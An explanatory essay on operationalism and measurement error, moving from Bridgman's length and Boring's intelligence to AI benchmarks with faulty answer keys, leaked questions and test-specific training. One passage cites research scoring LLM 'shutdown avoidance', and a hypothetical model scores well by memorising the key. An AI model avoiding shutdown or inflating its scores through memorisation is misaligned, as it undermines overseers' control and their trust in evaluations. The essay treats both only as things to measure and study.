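# Operational definitions and the possibility of measurement error

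## Operational definitions and measurement error

An operational definition fixes a concept by the procedure people use to measure or apply it. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. Scientists like such definitions because laboratories that follow the same procedure can compare results without first agreeing on what hunger is. Operationalism is the much stronger philosophical view that a concept means nothing more than the procedure used to measure it. Tolman did not hold this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he never denied that hunger is a subjective feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment.

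Operationalism holds that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, which makes it hard to see how the procedure's result could be wrong. Physicists have faced this problem with metre bars and thermometers, and psychologists with intelligence tests. It also arises with the tests that developers use to compare AI systems, where the answer key sometimes contains errors.

### Bridgman's thesis

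The classic statement of the view comes from the physicist Percy Williams Bridgman. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that people know what they mean by length if they can tell the length of any object, and that a physicist needs nothing more. Finding a length requires physical operations, so fixing those operations fixes the concept. He then generalised: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", and the concept is synonymous with that set. The operations are physical for a physical concept such as length and mental for a mathematical one such as continuity. He also required the set to be unique, because a concept with two sets of operations would be ambiguous in use.

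Bridgman argued against the older habit of defining concepts by their properties. His example was Newton's absolute time, which Newton defined as flowing evenly without regard to anything external. Bridgman objected that nature may contain nothing with those properties. He found that all the ways people actually measure time relate one thing to another, and concluded that "absolute time" is meaningless. He distinguished this from saying that absolute time does not exist, because his conclusion concerns the physicist's concepts and adds no new fact about nature.

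Bridgman applied the same test to questions, holding that a question has meaning only if someone could find operations that would answer it. The mathematician Clifford had asked whether everything in the solar system, including measuring rods, might be changing size together as it moves through space. No operation with a measuring rod could detect the change, so Bridgman concluded that the question, in its original sense, had no meaning.

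### Relativity and high pressure

The main stimulus was the treatment of simultaneity in Einstein's special theory of relativity. Before Einstein, physicists assumed that whether two events happen at the same time does not depend on who is observing them. Einstein asked how an observer could find out. If two flashes occur at the same place, an observer there can simply watch, but if they occur far apart, the observer needs a further procedure. Einstein proposed counting distant flashes as simultaneous if their light arrives together at the point midway between them. A second observer, moving relative to the first, can apply the same procedure to the same flashes and get the opposite answer, so simultaneity depends on the observer's motion as well as on the events.

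Bridgman was struck that physicists could have allowed for this in advance. If they had asked what operations lay behind "at the same time", they would have noticed that those operations require an observer, whose motion might make a difference. He thought a young science could be excused for one such shock but should be reproached for a second. He wrote that physicists should watch the points where one procedure takes over from another if they hoped to "render unnecessary the services of the unborn Einsteins".

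Bridgman's laboratory work probably led him in the same direction. He had invented a seal that tightened as the pressure behind it rose, which let him reach pressures at which existing gauges failed. He then had to work out what it meant to say that he had reached a given pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unsurprising that someone in that position came to worry about concepts that no available method could measure.

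Kemble and Birch (1970) give the details in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. Bridgman's first papers, from 1908 and 1909, reached 6,500 kilograms per square centimetre (one such unit is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere), but he seems to have cared more about establishing a sound pressure scale than about setting a record. By 1910 he was reporting pressures of 20,000 and above. In 1911 he described a free-piston gauge usable up to 13,000, and he used it to check a more convenient gauge, a coil of manganin wire whose electrical resistance changes with pressure. An earlier experimenter had found that the resistance changed linearly with pressure up to about 4,200 atmospheres, and Bridgman showed that this held to at least 12,000.

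How much this influenced Bridgman is less certain than Einstein's influence on him. Kemble and Birch trace his philosophy to 1914, when a colleague died and he had to teach two advanced courses in electrodynamics, a subject whose underlying ideas he found obscure. They then follow it through his 1922 book on dimensional analysis, a way of drawing conclusions from the units in which physicists express quantities. But they also suppose that he first used "operational" to mean something close to his daily work with pumps, gauges and a notebook. In his preface, Bridgman wrote only that he had felt the need for firmer foundations throughout his experimental work.

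### Length by ruler and by light

Bridgman worked out the case of length most fully. To measure a house, someone lays a rod against it, marks where the rod ends, slides the rod along in a straight line until its near end sits on the mark, and counts how often it fits. This procedure requires care because heat lengthens the rod, gravity distorts it when it stands upright, and a magnetic rod may respond to forces unrelated to the house. Bridgman thought a full list of the precautions would fill a large treatise.

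To measure distances across a county, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it through a theodolite (an instrument for measuring angles), and calculates the remaining distances by geometry. The sides of the triangles are beams of light, so the calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that triangles made of light obey Euclid's geometry. Measuring with a rod requires neither assumption. Bridgman called the concept of length based on the rod "tactual" and the one based on light "optical".

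Beyond the earth, length can only be measured optically. Astronomers in Bridgman's day calculated the moon's distance from two angles, observed from opposite ends of the earth's diameter. For remote stars they relied on rougher inferences, such as the connection between a star's brightness and its spectral type. Physicists also measure very small lengths indirectly. They calculate the distance between planes of atoms in a crystal, about 3 hundred-millionths of a centimetre, by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. So for Bridgman, the statement that a star is 100,000 light years away differed in kind, not just in size, from the statement that a goal post is 100 metres away.

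He held that, strictly, different operations define different concepts, and each should have its own name. But he allowed physicists to use the single word "length" for convenience, as long as measurements by rod and by light beam agree, within experimental error, wherever both can be made.

Bridgman later thought he had put the general formula too strongly. In *Operational analysis* (1938), he complained that he had seldom seen a printed discussion of his method that he considered even fair. In the same article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now said that knowing the meaning of a term requires knowing the conditions under which he would use it, which is a looser demand. At a symposium in 1953, he said he abhorred the word "operationalism", which is still used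 for the 1927 formula.

### Boring on intelligence

Four years before Bridgman's book, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence by the tests used to measure it. During the First World War the US Army had given intelligence tests to its recruits, and the results put the "mental age" of the average American adult at about fourteen. The figure alarmed the public, and Boring thought much of the alarm came from a confusion about words.

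In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring (1923) began with testers' observation that people get very different scores on an intelligence test. They cannot greatly change their scores by retaking it, however hard they try, and a different test shows roughly the same differences between them. Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test" and concluded from these observations that anyone who wants to measure intelligence has to begin by equating it with the ability to score well on such tests.

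People often quote that sentence alone, but in the essay Boring immediately called it a narrow definition and a point of departure, to be kept only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He would have preferred a technical term, because the ordinary word "intelligence" covers so much more, but he thought it was too late to change it. To extend the definition, he proposed that researchers compare test scores with people's performance at other things. The correlations would show how far each ability depends on intelligence and how far on some special skill. By the end of the essay he was describing intelligence as a "common factor" in many abilities, something like power in physics, which develops mostly in childhood.

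Because Boring defined intelligence narrowly, he saw no paradox in the army's having competent surgeons who scored low on the test. He considered the knowledge and skill that surgery needs to be special abilities, and the test score had never been a rating of the whole mind.

The journalist Walter Lippmann was attacking the tests at about the same time. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), he warned readers not to assume that a test is like a foot rule or a pair of scales just because its results are numbers. He wrote that people can trust a pair of scales if it agrees with the standard pound at the Bureau of Standards in Washington, but that intelligence testers have no comparable standard to check against.

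### Error and calibration

A kitchen scale can be checked against a standard, such as a 500-gram brass weight. If the scale always reads 20 grams high, it will show 520 grams. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), an international body, maintains the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the science of measurement. Its entry *measurement error* defines error as the measured value minus a reference value, so the scale's error is plus 20 grams. The entry distinguishes error in this sense from a mistake, such as reading the display upside down.

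Now let the scale be a little unsteady as well. The cook weighs the brass weight five times and gets 519, 522, 520, 518 and 521 grams. The scatter is random error, the part that varies unpredictably between repetitions. Metrologists generally assume that it averages out to zero over many of them, and here the five readings do average 520. The remaining 20 grams are systematic error, which in JCGM's definition stays constant or varies in a predictable way when someone repeats the measurement. Each reading is then the sum of three parts:

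reading = true value + systematic error + random error

The true value of a quantity is the value it actually has, which may differ from the value a measurement gives. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the effect of random error but not of systematic error. A cook with only a bag of flour and a scale that reads 20 grams too high could weigh the flour a thousand times and get consistent results without discovering the error.

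The remedy is calibration, which JCGM describes as a two-step operation. First the cook places known weights on the scale and records its readings: 120 for 100 grams, 520 for 500, and 1,020 for 1,000. Then she uses that relation to turn any later reading into a result, in this case by subtracting 20. She can then measure the flour correctly without adjusting the scale.

A calibrated instrument inherits any error in its standard. Kemble and Birch record an example from Bridgman's laboratory in a footnote. For convenience, Bridgman calibrated his manganin gauges at a fixed point, the pressure at which mercury melts at 0 °C. From his 1911 observations he put that pressure at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre, and he relied on this value in all the compressibility measurements he made with those gauges. In 1963 other experimenters, using much more elaborate apparatus, got 7,715.6. If they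 were right, his value had been about 1 percent too low for half a century, and repeating measurements with gauges calibrated to it would not have revealed the error.

The cook knows the reference value of the brass weight, so she also knows the error. When the reference is the flour's true mass, there is still an error, but nobody knows exactly how large it is. Metrologists disagree about how much to rely on true values. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) leaves room for this disagreement by defining error relative to a reference value, which may be a true value.

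### Benchmarks, scores and two models

In AI, the nearest thing to the kitchen scale is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. In the simplest kind, every system gets the same questions and a program compares its answers with a stored key. The key's answer to a question is called the gold label. It can be wrong, because somebody wrote it, copied it from a textbook, or took it from a vote among hired annotators. The score is the number that the scoring rule produces, often the count of answers that match the key.

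A capability is something a system can do. People commonly take a benchmark score to indicate a capability, but that is a large inference. The score measures how the system did on particular questions, while "this model can do arithmetic" is also a claim about sums it hasn't been tested on.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 arithmetic questions and five wrong answers in its key. For one question, 17 times 6, the key gives 112 instead of 102. Model A works out every problem correctly, so it answers 102 and loses the point, as it does on the other four faulty questions. Model B has memorised the key, perhaps because its training data contained it, so it answers 112 and gets the point.

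| | Answers that match the key (the score) | Answers that are arithmetically right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 100 |
| Model B | 100 | 95 |

If someone reads the score as a measurement of how many problems a model answers correctly, A's score has an error of minus 5 and B's an error of plus 5. Both errors are systematic, since a second run with the same answers and the same key would repeat them. Subtracting 20 corrected the scale, but no single correction will fix both scores, because the faulty key lowers A's and raises B's.

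That reading takes its reference value from arithmetic, which is independent of the benchmark. Someone who defines arithmetical capability as the score on this benchmark, much as Boring provisionally defined intelligence, appears to have no such reference value. On that definition, model B is better at arithmetic than model A.

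## Why a procedure that defines a concept cannot measure it wrongly

According to Bridgman's formula, a concept means "nothing more" than a set of operations, so the operations that define a concept cannot measure it wrongly. If hunger means nothing more than hours without food, a sick rat that has refused food for a day is hungry, whatever else is true of it.

### The argument

The critics' objection fits into seven steps. Let P be the procedure that defines a concept, and Q any other procedure.

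1. The concept means nothing more than the result of carrying out P.
2. So the true value, in any given case, is the result P gives when someone carries it out properly.
3. A result is in error only if it differs from the true value.
4. So no result of P, properly obtained, is in error.
5. Q either defines a different concept or serves as an indirect way of finding out what P would give.
6. In the first case Q does not measure this quantity at all, and in the second the best it can do is agree with P.
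7. So no procedure can be a better measure of the quantity than P.

The word "properly" allows for mistakes in carrying out P. If a grading program crashes halfway through, or someone copies a score into the wrong row, nobody has properly carried out P, and an operationalist can discard the result. The argument concerns only results that people get by following P exactly.

Step 5 allows for indirect measurement. Schlesinger (1967), in the encyclopedia entry *Operationalism*, describes finding a body's length by timing its swing as a pendulum, since a known equation relates length to the time of a swing. An operationalist can reply that laying a rod along the body defines its length, and that the pendulum only measures it indirectly. The pendulum result can then be wrong, but only by disagreeing with the rod result, which is correct by definition however crude the rod is.

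Even the unsteady kitchen scale is a problem for step 2. It gave five different readings for one brass weight, though the cook took each one properly. If mass means what this scale shows, the weight had five masses within a few minutes, and there was no single value for the readings to scatter around.

Bridgman counted something close to step 4 as an advantage. He wrote that if physicists always describe experience in terms of experience, the description must correspond to it, and "we need never be embarrassed" as they had been in looking for Newton's absolute time. He meant the embarrassment of having a concept that fits nothing in nature, not of getting a wrong reading. He also wrote that "all our experience is subject to error", and he wanted anyone measuring with a warm rod to correct for its temperature. But if length is only what the operations yield, it is hard to see what makes the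 uncorrected figure wrong.

### Russell and Gillies

According to Schlesinger, L. J. Russell's 1928 review of Bridgman's book in *Mind* pointed out that scientists often call some operations better than others, and that they can do so only in relation to something beyond the operations. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, a history of operationism in psychology, finds that Bridgman himself distinguished better operations from worse. Green's own example is that most people would agree that an electronic digital watch measures time better than a spring-driven one. Green argues that this judgment has no meaning unless time is something beyond what particular devices show.

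Russell's objection holds only when "better" means "more accurate" and the procedure under criticism is the one that defines the concept. "Better" can also mean cheaper, or steadier from one day to the next, and an operationalist can say either without mentioning time itself. She can also say that the digital watch keeps closer to a third clock that everyone has agreed to use. But she can't say that the third clock runs slow, because its readings define time.

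Russell also objected that defining concepts by procedures would create too many of them. Bridgman had accepted that a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation define different concepts of length. According to Green's *Operationism again*, Russell replied that two different rulers must then also define different concepts, as must two people using one ruler, or one person using it at two different times. Green considers this decisive. If the concepts are separate, agreement between a ruler and a triangulation means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure around their belly both reading 37.

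If one scale shows 500 grams for a bag of flour and another shows 520, a strict operationalist must treat the readings as values of two different quantities, so they do not conflict. The physicist Henry Margenau made a similar point in *Philosophical problems concerning the meaning of measurement in physics*. He argued that if measurement were exempt from analysis, people would have to accept every measurement as true and should never ask which of two conflicting ones is correct, a question scientists ask continually.

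Donald Gillies raised a related objection in *Operationalism* (1972), which applies even when a concept has only one procedure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, there is no point in asking an extreme operationalist whether a method of measurement is valid, meaning whether it measures what people say it measures. The method defines the concept, so it is automatically valid "as a matter of convention or even tautology". Tal's *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013) lists this "automatic reliability" among the problems that led most later writers to avoid operationalism.

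When a procedure defines a concept, it measures that concept correctly by definition, so its success is not evidence that it is valid. A bathroom scale would be a valid test of intelligence if someone defined intelligence as the number it shows. According to the encyclopedia's entry, validity becomes a real question only when the concept has a broader meaning than the method, because the method's results may then fail to fit the rest of that meaning. Realists about measurement hold that quantities have values independent of the methods used to measure them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, they add that without such values it would be difficult to explain what scientists mean by accuracy and error, or why newer procedures tend to improve on older ones.

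### Three complaints about a measurement

Someone who calls a measurement bad may mean that the result is wrong, that another procedure would be better, or that the definition behind the procedure is poorly chosen. Critics of operationalism often confuse these claims, but the argument above does not apply to all three in the same way.

Green reports that Tolman proposed to measure a rat's demand for food by how many times it would run across an electrified grid to get some, as well as by its hours without food. Green objects that the grid test mixes bodily need with tolerance of electric shock. Suppose a psychologist nevertheless defines the demand for food as the number of crossings, and means nothing more by it. A rat that barely feels the shocks crosses 20 times. Step 4 rules out saying that 20 is too high, and step 7 rules out saying that weighing what the rat eats would measure the same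 demand better.

She can still give up the definition, perhaps because the number of crossings predicts nothing about how the rat behaves elsewhere and she wants a concept that does. Under strict operationalism she is free to do this, because choosing a definition is deciding which concept to use. The only reason she cannot give is that the number of crossings fails to capture how much the rat wants food.

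That restriction matters in the history of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel argued that scientists form concepts and theories together, and that they often have to modify their original operational criteria to keep the whole system simple. He thought operationalism would hinder this. Strictly, operationalism would allow these changes, but each would replace one concept with another, so none would count as learning more about the original quantity.

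In the arithmetic example, suppose "arithmetic ability" means only the benchmark score, so that model B has more of it than model A. A critic objects that the key is wrong about 17 times 6. The operationalist can agree that the answer is 102. But she defined arithmetic ability as matching the key, whether or not the key is correct, so the five faulty entries are part of what the phrase means and not errors in measuring it.

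If the critic corrects the five entries and scores the old answers again, A scores higher. Most people would say that the new ranking corrects a mistake in the first. On the strict view, the critic has defined a second quantity, on which the models rank in the opposite order, and the first ranking remains correct.

| Complaint | In the arithmetic example | Can a strict operationalist make it? |
|---|---|---|
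| A result is wrong | A's score of 95 is too low | Only if someone ran the test incorrectly |
| Another procedure is better | The corrected key measures arithmetic ability better | No, because the corrected key defines a different concept |
| The definition is ill chosen | The score is a bad thing to mean by "arithmetic ability" | Yes, if "bad" means not useful, but not if it means missing the real ability |

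Operationalists have replies, some of which make correcting the key part of the procedure. But under the plain 1927 formula, only the last complaint holds, and only in part.

### Wrong keys, leaked questions and training for the test

A better account of error has to deal with at least three ways a benchmark score can mislead. In the first, the answer key is wrong, so Model A loses a point for a right answer, and the account should explain why its score of 95 is too low.

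The second is leaked questions. Model B has both this problem and the faulty key, so to separate them, suppose the developers correct all five entries and B memorises the corrected key. B now scores 100, which is accurate as a count of correct answers. Yet if B then gets 40 out of 100 on new sums of the same kind, most people would say the benchmark overstated what it could do. Appealing to the true answers dealt with the faulty key, but it doesn't help here, because all of B's answers on the benchmark were arithmetically right.

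In the third case, a developer notices that the benchmark consists entirely of two-digit multiplication and trains a model on a million such problems, none of them from the test. The model learns to multiply two-digit numbers and scores 100 by working out the answers, but it cannot divide. The score is accurate as a measure of two-digit multiplication but too high as a measure of arithmetic, if "too high" makes sense at all. An account of error therefore has to specify which quantity the score was measuring.

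*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists nearly the same problems, under the names annotator error, contamination and gamification. It then remarks that people ultimately want reliable estimates of capabilities, not reliable benchmarks. The strict operationalist can't draw that distinction, because she defines the capability as the score. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for strong benchmark performance to indicate wider ability. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark was meant to test. A model that memorised the answer key meets neither condition. The model trained on two-digit multiplication meets the first, and whether it meets the second depends on which concepts the benchmark was meant to test.

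### How AI researchers define what they measure

Few people in AI would accept Bridgman's sentence without qualification, but some definitions come close. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids the word "intelligence", which has no agreed definition, and instead uses "capability", defined as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". Labels such as "shutdown avoidance" likewise stand for clusters of outputs under a scoring rule. This is a reasonable precaution for researchers who don't want to guess at a system's intentions. It amounts to operationalism only if "can do" means "scores". In the ordinary sense of "can do", a protocol with a faulty answer key can misreport what a system can do, but that error is impossible if the score defines the capability.

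More often, evaluators equate capability with score without saying so. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, observes that nearly all of them report a simple aggregate of performance. This implicitly treats a model's capability as its average performance on the kind of question asked.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how common this is. In *Measuring what Matters*, they reviewed benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and examined what each benchmark's creators claimed it measured and how they supported the claim. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark or did not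 concern capabilities, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon, the task and the metric separately. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A strict operationalist would see no need to record the phenomenon, because the task and the metric already define the concept. Exact matching, which the hypothetical arithmetic benchmark also uses, was the most common metric, and 81.3 percent of the benchmarks used it at least in part.

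Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of the papers defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 percent were contested, as with "harmlessness", which researchers understand in different ways. So of the 445 benchmarks, about 97 had no definition, about 166 had a contested one, and about 182, or two in five, had one that researchers widely accept.

The reviewers also looked for any evidence that the score measures the phenomenon, which psychologists call construct validity. They found some in 53.4 percent of the papers, leaving roughly 207 with none. Their standard was fairly lenient, since they counted papers that used real-world tasks so that the problems would resemble actual coding, and papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

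These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement scored 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. But the overall pattern would hold even with considerable disagreement about individual papers.

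The 207 research teams are not necessarily operationalists. Some may have thought the connection between score and ability too obvious to mention, and others may not have thought about it. Either way, without an argument that the score measures reasoning, a reader has to take the benchmark's validity for granted, which is what Gillies complained of. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that when there is also no definition of what a benchmark is meant to measure, nobody can tell whether it succeeds, whereas on the strict operationalist view it could not fail.

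*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same review: many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack construct validity, or evidence for it. The figures don't support a claim that strong, because a test can measure something well even if its makers never argued that it does, just as a kitchen scale can be accurate before anyone has calibrated it. Without that argument, though, people lack a reason to trust the test.

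In the first item of their checklist for new benchmarks, Bean and colleagues ask for a "precise and operational definition" of the phenomenon, and in the last section they ask for a justification of the benchmark's construct validity. These requests are compatible only if the definition leaves the phenomenon with some meaning beyond the score. For contested terms, they suggest saying what the term excludes, such as "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". A researcher who adds a similar clause to her definition of arithmetic ability has grounds for discounting model B's 100, but she can no longer claim that the ability is nothing more than the score.

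## Replies that keep the operational definition

An operationalist can accept that measurements go wrong, though not every way of doing so keeps Bridgman's thesis. She can call a result an error when someone failed to follow the procedure, or when two procedures that should agree do not. She can also treat her definition as provisional, or say that the score is an index, like a stock index, and judge it by its usefulness.

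### Failing to follow the procedure

The argument against operationalism excludes results that were obtained improperly. An operationalist can therefore treat many errors as failures to follow the procedure, because a full procedure involves much more than reading off a number. A physicist who measures a house with a warm rod and ignores the heat gets the wrong length even on an operational definition, because the definition specifies a standard temperature. Correcting for the heat gives the figure that a rod at that temperature would have given, so the operationalist can explain the correction without mentioning a true length beyond the operations.

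Bridgman admitted that nobody writes such procedures out in full, and thought that the usual precautions "would occur to every physicist". For very small lengths he considered stacks of precision gauge blocks. The experimenter has to clean off dirt, then films of moisture, then films of gas, until she is working in a vacuum. She then finds that the blocks consist of atoms and have no definite edges.

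If she says that a film of moisture matters because it makes the stack taller than it should be, she is using an outside standard. She can say instead that her results vary from one stacking to the next until she dries the blocks. Bridgman reasoned this way about the path and acceleration of a rod as someone moves it along a house. Physicists left those details out because varying them had made no difference to the result, and he expected them to add the details if more accurate experiments ever showed an effect. On this view, precautions are meant to make results repeatable, and averaging over repetitions deals with the remaining scatter.

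Benchmarks have unwritten precautions too. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 14 benchmarks that an earlier project, HELM, had also run, but they left out the few worked examples that HELM showed each model before the questions. On ten of the benchmarks, the two projects ranked the three models they had both tested fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On the other four the average was 0.25, probably because models that had seen no examples gave answers in a form the scoring program could not match. Three models allow only a rough comparison, but Desai and colleagues dropped those four benchmarks because the rankings seemed to depend on something other than ability. A strict operationalist could not give that reason, because unless the benchmark's instructions mention worked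 examples, she has to treat the two ways of running it as equally proper or as tests of two different abilities.

In the arithmetic example, whether model A's score of 95 is mistaken depends on how the procedure is written down. If the instruction is "count the answers that match the stored key", nobody made a mistake and the score stands. If it is "count the answers that are arithmetically right", the key is only a tool for carrying out the instruction, like a tape measure with a misprinted mark. In that case, the five wrong entries in the key meant the instruction wasn't followed correctly, and A should have scored 100. An operationalist can correct the key without appealing to an outside standard or giving up her thesis, because multiplying 17 by 6 on paper is itself a procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman counted calculations as operations, of a kind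 he called "paper-and-pencil".

Leaked questions are harder for her to handle. She could exclude model B's run by adding a rule that a model must not have seen the questions. The rule wouldn't make results more repeatable, because B already scores 100 every time. Its purpose is to stop a model from scoring well without being able to do arithmetic, and anyone who gives that reason is using "arithmetic" to mean something beyond the score. She can still impose the rule without giving a reason. Even that is awkward for the model that trained on two-digit multiplication, because a rule against practising multiplication would also exclude models that learned arithmetic in the ordinary way.

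### Agreement between procedures

An operationalist who has more than one procedure can recognise a mistake in a second way, by comparing them, because Bridgman's condition for giving two procedures one name is that they agree "within experimental error" wherever both work. If a tape and a laser normally agree to the millimetre across a room, and today they differ by five centimetres, something has gone wrong with one of them.

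Bridgman himself put little weight on such agreement, and warned that more accurate experiments might one day separate the two procedures. Wilson, in *A Note on Operationism*, makes a stronger case for it. Suppose scientists define temperature by a mercury thermometer, and find a law that connects the density of objects with their temperature. They then try a platinum thermometer, which relies on the electrical resistance of a wire and works on some objects that the mercury one cannot measure. Let T₁ be the mercury reading, T₂ the platinum reading and D the density. The scientists discover that:

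- D = f(T₁) wherever the mercury thermometer works
- T₁ = T₂ wherever both work
- D = f(T₂) wherever the platinum thermometer works

The scientists can now define a single quantity, T, by saying that an object's T is N if either thermometer gives N. The readings agree wherever both thermometers work, so no object gets two values, and one law, D = f(T), covers the whole range. Wilson concedes that T is logically a new concept. But the scientists have a good reason to keep calling it temperature, since the same law now holds for more objects.

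An operationalist could build an account of error on this. If one thermometer departs from the others and its readings don't fit the density law, she can call it faulty. But she would first have to loosen Wilson's definition, because real thermometers never agree exactly. Under that definition, if a mercury thermometer reads 20.1 degrees and a platinum one reads 20.2, the object has both temperatures. Bridgman's phrase "within experimental error" avoids this, but it uses the idea of error that agreement was supposed to explain, so she would have to take the phrase to mean only the scatter of repeated readings.

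Psychologists took a similar step in the 1950s when they began using several measures of anything they couldn't observe directly, a practice they called converging operations. A psychologist studying anger might record both the loudness of a person's voice and their blood pressure, and distrust a high reading on one if the other stayed low. Green agrees that this is good practice but denies that it rescues operationalism. He argues that if there is no anger apart from the measures, there is "nothing for the operations to converge upon". He adds in his history of operationism that a strict operationalist shouldn't be uneasy when two supposed measures of one thing disagree. Without that unease, she has no reason to suspect an error.

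Wilson's example answers part of this. Mercury and platinum thermometers agree on one object after another and predict the same densities, whereas Green's thermometer and tape measure both read 37 but have nothing else in common. An operationalist can point to that difference without saying what explains it. However, she cannot say that the two thermometers agree but are both wrong. If two arithmetic benchmarks used the same faulty answer key, they would agree about every model, and model A would score five points too low on both.

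It is also unclear which AI benchmarks ought to agree. Desai and colleagues collected 56 benchmarks and grouped them by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias, or the refusal of harmful requests. They ran 53 models on them, set aside eight whose rankings were unreliable, and compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, as did knowledge benchmarks. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so their agreement is no evidence that they measure reasoning in particular. The correlations among benchmarks for bias, for refusal and for detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative.

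In an analysis of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Tests of gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than tests of gender bias from two different benchmarks. One widely used bias benchmark, BBQ, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

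A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A strict operationalist would have to say that each benchmark defines its own kind of bias, so she could find no measurement error in any of them.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found strong agreement even between benchmarks with quite different subjects. Zhu used public leaderboard scores as of 6 July 2026 for the 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) that had results on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks imitate paid work, and the other eight test areas such as academic knowledge and scientific coding. Every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the work benchmarks correlated with the others almost as strongly as with each other. When Zhu allowed for three underlying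 factors, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance the benchmarks shared.

Release dates accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on different benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks don't measure the same ability, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together in growing children. Removing the date trend lowered the first factor's share to 59.6 percent, though the sample was too small to estimate the size of the drop with any confidence.

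Correlations like these are also weaker than the agreement Bridgman asked for, which was agreement in the numbers themselves. Two benchmarks can rank the models the same way while one gives scores around 40 and the other around 90, so a high correlation could not show that A's 95 should have been 100. Someone also has to decide which procedures ought to agree. An operationalist can choose those that have agreed so far and share a law, as Wilson's thermometers do. But if she says that two benchmarks ought to agree because both test arithmetic, she has given up her thesis.

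### Provisional definitions

The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that operational definitions in psychology were never meant to give a concept's whole meaning. She writes that scientists were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) by saying what they would count as evidence of the thing they were studying. Boring's definition of intelligence fits this description, since he offered it as a starting point.

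Feest gives implicit memory as one of her examples in an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Researchers first identified it through priming tests. In one common kind, people who have recently read the word "garden" are more likely to complete "gar" as "garden", even if they don't remember reading it. Suppose someone does remember, and deliberately uses the word. If "implicit memory" meant only the test result, a psychologist would have to count this as implicit memory. But a psychologist who used the test as a temporary guide can say that it went wrong here, and can look for a version that rules out deliberate recall.

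But she has to judge the test against something, and she may have no better test. Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, suggests judging it against the concept's other uses. People who talk about temperature also heat, cool and melt things, which they can do without measuring anything. Chang considers a measurement method valid if it coheres with the rest of the concept's meaning.

Chang's example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who wanted to know how hot his kilns were. At those temperatures mercury boils away and glass melts, so no existing thermometer would work. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and he made a scale by assuming that, above red heat, the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. His zero was red heat, which is already above the boiling point of mercury, so the clay and mercury scales did not overlap. Chang observes that an operationalist could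 hardly ask for more, since Wedgwood had a new procedure and gave it a new scale.

But other people wanted to know what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit. Wedgwood connected the two scales through the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. The conversion put his air furnace at 21,877 °F, more than twice as hot as the surface of the sun.

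The chemist John Frederic Daniell argued that such figures could not be right. On the converted scale, silver melted at about four and a half times the temperature of a red heat visible in daylight. But chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and the little extra fuel and draught this takes could not account for such a large rise. The scale also put the melting point of cast iron more than 5,000 degrees above the heat at which smiths weld iron, although Daniell thought iron was already starting to melt at that heat. His arguments relied on what people knew about fires and metals, such as that burning more fuel produces more heat, and did not require a rival thermometer.

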